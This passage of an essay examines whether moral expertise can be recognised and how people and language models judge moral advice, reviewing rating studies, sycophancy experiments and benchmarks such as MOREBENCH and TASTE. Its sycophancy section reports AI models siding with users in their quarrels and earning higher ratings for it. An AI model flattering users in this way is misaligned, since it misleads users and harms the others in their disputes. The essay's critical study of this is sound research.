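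Daniel can use some of these. If one adviser is a cousin who stands to inherit more if nobody finds the son, Daniel has good reason to discount what the cousin says. He can also notice when an adviser has no answer to an obvious objection, although a fluent speaker may have an answer to everything and still be wrong. Counting how many advisers agree is less useful than it looks because, as Goldman pointed out, if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Qualifications depend on other experts, so Daniel would need a reason to trust those experts too.

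Past success is the most promising evidence in Goldman's account, because a novice can sometimes check it without any expertise. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Daniel could likewise check an adviser's record on factual questions, such as how families usually react to news like Ruth's. But he couldn't observe any event that would show the adviser had been right about how much a promise to the dead matters.

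Michael Cholbi calls a related difficulty the credentials problem. Only someone who already had moral expertise could tell whether a supposed expert gives correct advice in complicated situations, and that person wouldn't need the advice. So even if moral experts exist, the people they could help can't identify them. In effect, Cholbi denies that there is a useful generation–verification gap for moral advice.

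Disagreement between ethicists is a practical problem for people who build systems that give moral advice. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about how strongly each option served or violated four duties, and which option was right overall. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so if two ethicists disagreed, its designers would have had to choose between them before it could learn from the case.

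The best reply to Cholbi is that recognising expertise doesn't always require being able to answer the same questions. Daniel hadn't thought of the risk to Ruth's son, but he could see that it mattered as soon as someone mentioned it. If an adviser keeps raising points that he would have missed and that turn out to matter, he has good evidence that she notices more than he does. But this doesn't show that she weighs those points better than he does, so Cholbi's argument still applies to the weighing, which is the part of the advice Daniel finds hardest.

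Sarah McGrath argues that nobody has an independent way to check moral experts, unlike experts in most other subjects where people defer to them. Her point is much like Cummins's about intuitions. Schuster and Kilov give the example of two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous. A biopsy will settle it, and over time biopsies also show which dermatologist is right more often. When two ethicists disagree, the only way to tell which is right seems to be to make one's own moral judgment.

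One objection to McGrath's requirement is that it would also rule out expertise in mathematics. We can't check all of mathematics by some other method, yet we readily call mathematicians experts. The objection is fair, but mathematicians' agreement can take the place of an outside check. They almost always end up agreeing about whether a proof works, and students who learn the subject come to see why. Moral philosophers agree in a similar way about whether an argument is valid, but after decades of discussion they are still divided on whether to push the man off the footbridge.

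Moral experts have a track record of sorts, if we look back far enough. In about 1785, when sex between men was a capital crime in England, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that it harmed nobody and that the law shouldn't punish it. Many people today are sure he was right. They didn't get that confidence from Bentham, whose essay stayed unpublished until the twentieth century, so they can treat his conclusion as evidence that he judged well, and perhaps that his utilitarian method is a good one. Checking his record this way requires a moral judgment, but people are far surer of that judgment than of any expert's credentials.

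It is easy to remember only the views that later generations came to share. To use such a record properly, someone would have to list what Bentham and his rivals said on many questions before checking which views became accepted, and count the misses as well as the hits. Even then, the record would cover only questions on which people have since become confident, and success on these easy cases is little evidence of success on hard ones like Daniel's.

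## What do people's ratings of AI moral advice show?

Someone who asks for moral advice usually has no answer key and no good way to choose between experts, so she reads the advice and decides whether it seems good. In the last few years, researchers have studied these judgments by asking people to rate moral answers from language models and from other people. The raters have mostly liked the models' answers at least as much as the human ones.

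The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the ratings are poor evidence about the quality of today's AI advice. They are better evidence about how people judge advice, because people haven't changed much since 2023. Readers who preferred one answer to another may have recognised better reasons, but they may also have liked the wording, trusted the supposed author or enjoyed being told they were right.

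### Better reasons or better prose

For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten actions was or wasn't wrong. Some actions threatened or harmed someone, such as holding a man at gunpoint to get money for drugs, while others only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The researchers paired the best student answer for each action with GPT-4's first answer. Then 299 US adults compared the answers in each pair without knowing who wrote them. They were asked ten questions, including which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous.

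Among the 286 people in the final analysis, GPT-4's answers did better on seven of the ten questions. The average participant agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student. The difference was largest for intelligence, at about three pairs, and there was none for compassion. Only seven people suspected that a computer had written any of the answers, so opinions about AI can't explain the result.

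The gunpoint pair is an example of what participants compared. Both answers condemn the man. The student's answer describes the victim as hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention, and focuses on how much the attack affected him. GPT-4's answer refers to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A careful reader could prefer GPT-4's answer because it relies less on invented details, but someone reading carelessly could also prefer it because "personal autonomy" sounds philosophical.

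A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), argues that style explains the ratings. The two sets of answers did differ in style. GPT-4's averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to keep its answers short. When participants later learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, a typical participant identified it in seven pairs out of ten. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

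The pattern of the ratings also fits this explanation, since formal prose might well make an author seem more intelligent but not more compassionate. But better reasoning could have the same effect. As Aharoni and colleagues point out, style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what an answer means. Mentioning the victim's rights, for example, is both a choice of words and a reason.

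Undergraduates answering a few questions for researchers may not be trying very hard, so *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. Across 50 dilemmas, 900 raters judged the model's advice better on qualities that included trustworthiness and correctness. Nobody had any way to check which advice was correct, so the correctness ratings show only which advice seemed correct to the raters, who could again have been responding to style.

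### When the styles match

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before it answered twenty letters to *The Ethicist*. The Times had published all twenty after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have seen Appiah's answers in training. In Dillion and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o may have seen some of his answers, because its training data overlapped in time with some of the columns.

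The raters included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of experts. The researchers invited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), and 17 responded. None of the raters knew which advice came from the AI.

Some participants read one piece of advice for each letter and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on average, but the data were compatible with anything from a 0.26-point advantage for Appiah to a 0.48-point advantage for GPT-4. Other participants read both pieces and chose the more useful one, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time. These results don't conflict, because people who see two answers together may notice differences they would miss in separate ratings, and a 57% preference is small enough that it could fail to show up in the single ratings.

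The experts are the most interesting group because they might catch flaws that other readers miss. Of the 17 experts, 11 compared the answers directly and six gave single ratings. The 11 chose GPT-4's answers 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, their true rate of preference could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. So we can't tell from this study whether experts judge moral advice differently from the online participants (who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time) or the business students (51.3%).

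The 57% could also have come about in very different ways. Perhaps GPT-4's advice was better for 11 or 12 of the letters and nearly everyone recognised this, which would mean that people are excellent judges of moral advice. Or perhaps each reader chose almost at random, with a slight lean towards GPT-4, which would mean that people can barely tell two competent answers apart.

We can distinguish these by checking how often readers of the same letter chose the same answer. Meincke and colleagues don't report this directly, but they report how much preferences varied between letters in a larger experiment with the same advice. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that two random readers would make the same choice only about 54% of the time, as they would if 64% of readers chose one answer to each letter and 36% chose the other. If one answer was better, the average reader would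 be right at most 64% of the time, even if the majority was right about every letter.

This doesn't make them bad judges, because the answers may have been about equally good, or readers may have wanted different things. For four of the letters, people who read the advice chose the AI less often than people who were only asked which kind of adviser they would prefer. One of these letters was about moving unattended gear on a beach, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Looking back at the four letters, the researchers noticed that Appiah told the writer clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

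*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes some scholars' view that an AI adviser should help people reflect and question their assumptions instead of acting as an authority. By that standard, the less definite answer might have been the better one. Someone who wants an instruction and someone who wants help with thinking can rate the usefulness of the same advice differently without either being mistaken.

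GPT-4 imitated one of Appiah's replies, which makes style a less likely explanation for its ratings but doesn't rule it out. The researchers acknowledge that participants judged the advice's substance and writing quality together, and that GPT-4 may simply have put its points more smoothly.

### Who gets the credit

In the larger experiment, 642 people recruited online each considered five of the twenty letters. One group saw no answers and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters. A second group read the expert's and the AI's answers, labelled by source, and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

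The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question changed. People who saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is much clearer. Readers were randomly assigned to see the labels or not, and both groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the labels must explain the difference of about seven percentage points, apart from sampling error. The labels also changed the ratings. Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's when readers knew who had written each piece, and 0.11 points lower when they didn't, though the second difference could be due to chance.

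This contrasts with an experiment Mercier and Sperber report, in which people evaluated equally strong arguments similarly whether they trusted or distrusted the source. The readers of the moral advice had the full reasoning in front of them and still favored the human author. This may be reasonable, because a reader can't check how well an adviser has weighed a promise against a friend's interests, so she has some reason to care who did the weighing. She may also think that a philosopher with a reputation to protect will take more care. In either case, her rating partly reflects her view of the adviser, so it measures the advice less directly.

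For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. The scenarios ranged from when to buy a computer to whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Then 230 new participants read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

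With the original answers, participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set and 71% for the newer model's set. They agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Yet in dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone would have to do the harm personally, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people are biased against answers they attribute to AI, even though they sometimes unknowingly prefer the AI's answers.

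The bias may be real, but participants' guesses about who wrote an answer are weaker evidence for it than labels would be. A participant might agree less with an answer because she believed an AI wrote it, or she might dislike the answer first and then conclude that an AI wrote it. The preference for the AI's answers is also ambiguous, because the measure averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. In the dilemmas about doing harm personally, the newer model approved of the harm less often than people did. Participants who also disapproved could have agreed with its verdicts without being impressed by its reasons.

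The same experiments are some evidence that style doesn't explain everything. Participants tended to attribute an answer to an AI if it was long, had no typing errors and didn't use the first person. But in the original sets of answers, none of these features predicted whether participants agreed with an answer. Agreement isn't quite the same as a judgment of quality, but if polish strongly influenced how people judge moral answers, we would expect it to have some effect on agreement.

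The researchers also had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add a few errors. Participants then found the AI's answers harder to spot, and showed no preference for them in the dilemmas about doing harm personally. But the preference for that model's answers hadn't been statistically significant even before the rewriting, so there may have been little preference to remove, and the result doesn't show that polish had caused it.

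Krügel and colleagues (2025) found that advice moved people's moral judgments with or without a justification, so people's agreement with a fully argued answer doesn't show that the argument convinced them. Aharoni and colleagues mention earlier research in which advice influenced people's moral judgments similarly whether they thought it came from a language model or from a moral adviser. This influence also creates a problem for collecting ratings, because the advice may already have changed the views readers use to judge it.

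### Advice that takes your side

The strongest evidence that ratings can mislead comes from experiments on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same title and adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

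The first experiment used four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the voters had blamed the post's writer, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. The researchers asked participants to imagine being the writer. Some then read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a critical one, which GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the human critics' arguments while keeping its own style.

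People who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points (about 62%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who read the critical one. They were also about 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the reply they read about 9% higher than the other group did theirs.

In the second experiment of the 2025 version, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Users of the supportive version felt about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and again rated the replies higher in quality.

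These ratings depended on whether the reply took the reader's side, not on its tone. In the first experiment, half of each group read a version that sounded like a close friend, and the other half read a more neutral one. The friendlier tone had no reliable effect on judgments of quality.

The experiment added in 2026 also varied the label. Participants read the same replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The human label raised the quality rating by 0.64 points on the seven-point scale. But it made no reliable difference to how far the reply changed people's view of who was in the right, so a low rating doesn't show that a reader has resisted bad advice.

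The supportive replies were also less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Readers could have checked for this flaw. It is the same kind of omission as leaving Ruth's son out of the advice to Daniel, and it should be easier to spot in a quarrel, which always involves at least one other person. Yet readers rated these replies higher. In the earlier version of the paper, people also described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

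### Were the raters wrong?

We can only say that people rated the worse answer higher if we have a standard for which answer was worse. The experiments with Reddit posts used the consensus of the site's voters, who had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the reply that agreed with them counted as better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these voters may have the norms and biases of a particular population, although judgments from people recruited online led to similar conclusions about how sycophantic models are. Someone who thinks a crowd can be wrong about a family quarrel won't accept that consensus settles which reply was better. Still, the voters had reached a clear view on each of the four posts, so it would be surprising if they had been wrong about all of them.

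The live conversations had no such standard. The critical version condemned every participant, whatever they had done. Some had presumably behaved well and were right to give its replies a low rating. The researchers had also chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business, so nobody can say how many participants were at fault.

Suppose half of the participants were at fault and all of them judged perfectly. Those at fault would prefer the critical version, and the rest would prefer the supportive one. If their preferences were equally strong, the two versions would have the same average rating. The supportive version's higher average therefore means either that participants favored their own side or that well over half of them were in the right. The first explanation is more natural, especially given the result with the Reddit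 posts, but the live experiment alone doesn't establish it.

The experiments also can't show whether support raised the ratings or criticism lowered them, because they didn't include a neutral reply for comparison. The researchers had considered including one, but they found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. For example, someone who describes a quarrel and gets practical suggestions, with no comment on her behavior, may conclude that the adviser thinks she did nothing wrong.

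### The person in the quarrel and the person watching it

Suppose Ana cancels on a friend to put her mother first, and the friend is furious. Ana describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that she was right. If she rates this reply, she is also rating a verdict on herself. A low rating would mean admitting that she may have treated her friend badly and perhaps owes an apology, so she has a reason to rate the reply highly. Her friend would have a reason to rate it low, and a stranger would have neither reason.

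Ana also knows exactly what she promised and how her mother sounded on the phone, so she could catch mistakes about these that the stranger would miss. But she knows less about how Saturday looked to her friend, and the chatbot knows only what she told it. If she didn't mention that her friend had nobody else to ask, the reply will leave that out too, and she is unlikely to mark the reply down for her own omission.

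For these reasons, how people rate moral advice as bystanders may not tell us much about how they rate it in their own case. Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium leaves out judgments people make when they have something to gain, so it would exclude Ana's rating. Aharoni's and Garcia's participants judged answers about invented situations. Meincke's readers of the labelled and unlabelled advice had to imagine being the letter-writer, but they had nothing to lose if the advice was harsh. Chatbot users often ask about their own disputes. They then have a personal interest in the answers they rate, and developers may use those ratings in training.

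However, Cheng and colleagues didn't test bystanders, so their experiments don't measure how much self-interest matters. One result suggests that a real stake isn't necessary. The supportive reply changed people's view of who was in the right much more when they imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel than when they discussed their own. People have probably already made up their minds about their own quarrel, while someone who has just read about a stranger's may take the reply as evidence. If it convinces her that she was in the right, she will think it is a good reply, and persuasion would explain her high rating better than vanity does.

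An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could show the same reply supporting the writer to people who imagine being the writer, people who imagine being the other person in the dispute, and people with no part in it. If only the first group rates the reply highly, they are favoring themselves. If all three groups do, the reply has probably persuaded them. Asking everyone for a verdict before they read the reply would show how much it changed their minds.

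### Telling recognition from liking

None of these experiments had a moral answer key, and how much this matters depends on what makes an answer better. If the better answer is the one most readers would prefer, then Aharoni, Dillion and Meincke measured something close to it, at least for the kinds of readers they recruited. If it is the one with better reasoning, they measured it only as far as readers can recognise good reasoning, which is the ability in question. Cheng's experiments with Reddit posts come closest to testing that ability because they used a standard independent of the participants' ratings, though that standard was still other people's opinion.

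The scenarios also limit what such studies can find. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, found that the vast majority use prepared scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. Studies of human raters often have the same weakness. Someone who writes to a newspaper column has already decided which facts matter, so raters rarely have the chance to notice that something important is missing.

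A better experiment could use an answer with a known flaw. For example, researchers could write two versions of the advice to Daniel about Ruth's secret, for a case where the genetic test has found an inherited mutation. The first considers whether her son needs a warning. The second leaves the son out but is otherwise the same, including the verdict on whether to tell the daughters. Almost anyone would accept that the first version is better, whatever they think about deathbed promises. Researchers could also add a false statement about the test or a contradiction between two of the reasons.

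Next, they would write each version in two styles, one plain and one polished. Readers would choose between a sound answer and a flawed one, with only the sound answer polished in some pairs and only the flawed one polished in others. A reader who cares only about substance would always pick the sound answer, while one who cares only about style would always pick the polished one.

Most people would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose readers choose the sound answer 90% of the time when it is better written, but only 30% of the time when it is worse written. Overall they are right 60% of the time, which suggests a modest ability to judge. We can separate the effects of substance and style if we assume that each multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by a fixed amount. The odds of choosing the sound answer are 9 to 1 when it is better written and 3 to 7 when it is worse written. Multiplying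 these odds cancels out the effect of style and leaves the square of the effect of substance, which is about 3.9. Substance alone therefore gives odds of about 2 to 1, so these readers would choose the sound answer about 66% of the time if both answers had the same style. Style alone gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favor of the better-written answer, so it influences these readers considerably more than substance does.

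Researchers could vary the source label, the verdict and the reader's role in the dispute in the same way. None of the studies above compared judging with writing. To do that, researchers could also ask the same readers to write their own advice, then check it for the same kinds of flaw.

This design works only for flaws that people can agree on, so it can't test whether readers give a promise to a dying woman the right weight. But researchers could still test whether a reader's preference stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes. Suppose one answer gives priority to the promise and the other to the daughters, and the reader chooses between them twice, with the writing styles swapped the second time. If she picks the more polished answer both times, she has favored the promise once and the daughters once. If one priority is better than the other, one of those choices was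 wrong. A reader who reverses herself on 30% of such pairs is therefore wrong in at least 15% of her choices. This figure is only a minimum, because even a reader who never reverses herself could be wrong every time.

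## Can language models judge moral answers better than they write them?

We lack an experiment in which the same person writes moral answers and judges them by the same standard. This experiment is fairly easy to run on a language model, which can answer a thousand questions and then mark its own answers. Researchers have done this with many questions that have known answers, but on moral questions they have mostly measured writing and judging separately.

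### Measuring the gap in one model

The usual method starts with a set of questions and an answer key. A model answers each question several times, say ten, and its answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random. The same model then scores the answers without seeing the key, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring answer to each question. If 40% of all the answers are right but 52% of the kept ones are, the model's judgment has added 12 percentage points. If only 40% of the kept ones are right, its judgment did no better than picking at random.

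A simpler test has the model judge answers it didn't write. Researchers ask the model a question, and separately ask it whether a proposed answer, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, is right. The difficulty depends heavily on which wrong answers they choose. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model's own mistakes may be harder still to reject, since whatever led the model to produce them may also lead it to accept them.

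Neither test means much when there are only two possible verdicts, since a model can't be better at judging those than at producing them. A gap doesn't always appear even on questions with many possible answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Yuda Song and colleagues found none on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Models can recognise some facts they fail to recall, as people often do with names. But a model that never learned who won a prize in 1974 has nothing to compare a proposed winner with, which may help explain the result.

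### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts so that they could control what their models had read. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models on the sentences, using two sizes from each of four model families. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell the right cure from a wrong one.

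The models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could often confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but almost never name it. With more training, this gap closed in most models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon stopped producing the right answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and never fell as far.

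The researchers then changed the training sentences to name a different cure. The models now gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked whether each cure was right, they answered yes to both the new one and the old one. Their training text never described the old cure as wrong.

So for facts, the gap appears when a model has read something often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. This could help explain the result on Natural Questions, because there would be little or no gap on facts a model knows very well or not at all. The tests also differed in that Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson's judged answers the researchers supplied.

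Larger commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. But it accepted 80% of the correct scores they proposed and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If half of the proposed scores were correct, about 87% of the scores it accepted would be correct, by the formula for accepted answers (*g* = 0.5, *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.12). More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change its overall accuracy at either task.

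The finding about replaced answers is the most worrying one for ethics. Moral opinion changes while old books remain, so a model trained on both Victorian and modern marriage advice might give modern advice when asked, yet still approve of an eloquent letter telling a wife to obey her husband. The analogy isn't perfect, because many modern writers say outright that the Victorians were wrong about this, whereas the invented sentences never mentioned the old cure.

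Daniel's question about Ruth's secret is different, because thoughtful people have defended both answers without settling it. A model could easily approve both a good case for silence and an equally good case for telling, so its approval wouldn't help Daniel find out which answer is right, if either is. He could make the model choose between them, but its choice might depend on which case was better written.

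### Learning to judge without learning to write

It might seem impossible to train a model to recognise good answers without also making it better at writing them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that it is possible, even for a judge whose scores come directly from how likely the model is to write each answer. The score in this method is

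*β* × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where *β* is a fixed positive number. An answer scores well if training has made the model more likely to write it, however unlikely it still is.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution to a puzzle once in a billion attempts. Training then makes every correct solution ten times likelier and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged. Correct solutions now score about 2.3*β* and wrong ones about zero, so the model judges solutions perfectly, but it still writes a correct one only once in a hundred million attempts. In general, to separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin of *δ*, training never has to multiply the chance of writing a right answer by more than *e* to the power *δ*/*β*, so a chance that was tiny before training can stay tiny.

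The researchers checked this with a task much like the number puzzle, in which the model had to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, a small model could tell a correct route from an incorrect one in 99.3% of new pairs, but it couldn't produce a single correct route, even for the networks it had trained on.

A model could therefore, in principle, be a far better judge of moral answers than a writer of them. But labels for moral answers have to come from people, who may be wrong, whereas a simple program can label routes as correct or incorrect. Razin and colleagues also found that judges of this kind rely heavily on particular words and tended to do worse than a closely related kind of judge on paraphrased or translated answers. If such a judge learned to reward advice that mentions "autonomy", it might give a lower score to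 advice that makes the same point in plainer words.

### Turning a dilemma into a checklist

One way to get labels for moral answers is to ask philosophers what a good answer should contain. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in total. Each criterion describes one thing an answer should or shouldn't do and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed every list.

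A very short list for Daniel's case might look like this:

- It points out that Ruth's son may have inherited a risk of cancer (+3).
- It explains why a promise might still matter after the person has died (+2).
- It suggests a way to warn the son without telling the daughters (+2).
- It advises Daniel to lie to the daughters (−3).

A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions into a score. Suppose an answer mentions the son's risk and a way to warn him, and doesn't recommend lying, but doesn't explain why the promise matters. It would earn eight of the ten points, including three for not recommending lying.

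The list replaces a hard question, whether this is good advice, with several much easier ones, such as whether the advice mentions the son's risk. To see how well models answer the easier questions, the researchers had two experts independently grade three models' answers to 100 dilemmas. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then compared several model judges' grades with one expert's on 7,176 decisions. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed criteria and wrongly credited ones. The researchers went on to use a much cheaper model, which scored 76.

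If met and unmet criteria were equally common, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that the two experts agreed about 88% of the time, and an F1 score of 77 would correspond to roughly 77% agreement between the model and the expert. This comparison slightly understates the models' reliability, because the researchers calculated F1 separately for five subsets of the answers and reported the lowest. Still, the models were probably less reliable than a second expert would have been.

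The criteria don't seem to favour particular verdicts. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong answers defending opposite conclusions, and these scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect. Thirty dilemmas could be too few to detect a modest bias, but the result fits the idea that people can assess moral reasoning without agreeing on the verdict. The criteria also distinguished between answers that the experts had written to be weak, middling or strong.

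The philosophers did most of the moral judging here. They decided what belonged on each list and how much it counted, and the model judge mainly had to check answers against the lists. An answer gets no credit for noticing something important that both experts overlooked, and no extra credit for finding a better option than any they thought of. A criterion can require an answer to explain how it weighs the promise against the daughters' interests, but it is much harder to write one that tests whether the weights are right without assuming the philosopher's own.

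Long answers also have an advantage because they have more chances to mention something on the list. In several model families, the largest model's reasoning didn't score highest, possibly because smaller models write out more of their thinking. The researchers therefore also report scores adjusted for length.

Subtracting GPT-5's scores as a writer from its score as a judge would be meaningless, because they measure different things. As a writer, its reasoning satisfied between 52% and 85% of the philosophers' criteria, depending on their type, which measures how much of their list it came up with on its own. As a judge, it scored 77, which measures how accurately it could tell whether an answer met criteria it had been given.

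### Noticing what nobody pointed out

A model judging without a checklist has to notice omissions itself, which is much the same task as remembering what to include when writing. The things models miss when they write are therefore a clue to what they would miss as judges. If a model overlooks Ruth's son when it writes advice to Daniel, it will probably overlook him again when it grades someone else's advice that leaves him out. It has a better chance of noticing the omission if it compares two answers and one of them mentions him.

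In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well models pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to twelve published dilemmas. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs, without checklists, and judged, among other things, which better identified what mattered morally. Four of the models did better than the lay people at this, and none did worse. The ratings imply that people would choose GPT-4o's response over a lay person's about 58% of the time.

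Published dilemmas make it easy to identify what matters, since their writers have already removed almost everything irrelevant. The second experiment used twelve new scenarios that avoided loaded words and included irrelevant details, as real situations do. Three of the six models now did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered. People would have chosen Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response over a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment, but only about 41% in the second. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the lay people.

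The lay responses had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of several for each dilemma but used each model's first attempt. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models' results got worse. The models are also old, and current ones may notice much more.

A bigger problem is that the raters were lay people who had to notice omissions themselves. In the version published in 2026, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues report that in the first experiment an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. That is less agreement than it sounds, because with roughly eight to twelve raters per comparison, random choices would have produced an average majority of 61% to 64%.

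Some flaws should be easier for a judge to catch. Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, analysed more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, and found that some models systematically gave reasons that didn't fit the action they chose. Anyone can spot this by comparing the reasons with the verdict, even without a view about the dilemma. If the models that make this mistake could find it in their own answers, they would be at least slightly better at judging moral answers than at writing them.

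### When the rating depends on who is asking

A good judge shouldn't rate an act as worse because the person asking is a debt collector. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested whether a user's profession affects such ratings, using 12,000 conversations with two small models. The user mentioned having one of twenty professions and talked about the work in neutral terms for four messages, then asked the model to rate how wrong a single act was, such as cheating or breaking a promise, from 0 to 100.

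Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave killing an average rating of 99.5, and the user's profession barely changed this. But GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between professions, and Gemini's varied by 22. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsher ratings, while community organisers got milder ones.

Some of this may be sensible, because "breaking the law" could mean blocking a road at a protest or defrauding a casino, and the user's job hints at which they mean. GPT-4.1 mini's tendency to rate breaking the law as worse than killing is harder to defend. That tendency was strongest when the user had a job such as judge or casino pit boss. Fourie and colleagues had no neutral condition, because in pilot tests the models guessed a profession when the user hadn't given one. So the experiment doesn't show which profession's ratings were closest to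 those the models would give a user who hadn't mentioned a job.

Rating an act is closer to producing a verdict than to judging an answer, but a model that judges advice usually sees the conversation it came from. If it rates breaking the law as much worse when the user is a debt collector, it will probably give a lower mark to advice that suggests a minor offence to that user. Comparing two answers to the same user wouldn't remove the problem, because the user's identity could still affect its choice between a law-abiding answer and a kinder one. The shifts in ratings between users were mostly larger for contestable acts than for grave ones, so they would probably do the most damage in hard cases.

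### Research proposals without an answer key

AI safety researchers also have to judge without an answer key, since they choose between research proposals before anyone knows which will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make these choices as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals from descriptions of 45 research problems. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each problem. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

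The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, their preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues they weren't paired with 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for the revised scores of researchers who felt strongly confident. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

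The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs when it reasoned for as long as it could, and on 48% when it reasoned only briefly. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. So by the researchers' standard, Opus 4.6 would have done little or no better than chance at picking the better of two of its own proposals. Of the results here, this comes closest to measuring how well a model judges its own work without an answer key, and it shows no clear benefit from having the model choose between its proposals. With only 92 pairs, though, the test could miss an advantage of several percentage points.

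Models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. This happened when both proposals addressed the same problem, as they did in 18 pairs. Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of those pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different problems. When the researchers removed the question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Models' choices also changed depending on which proposal came first, much as philosophers' judgments did with the trolley cases.

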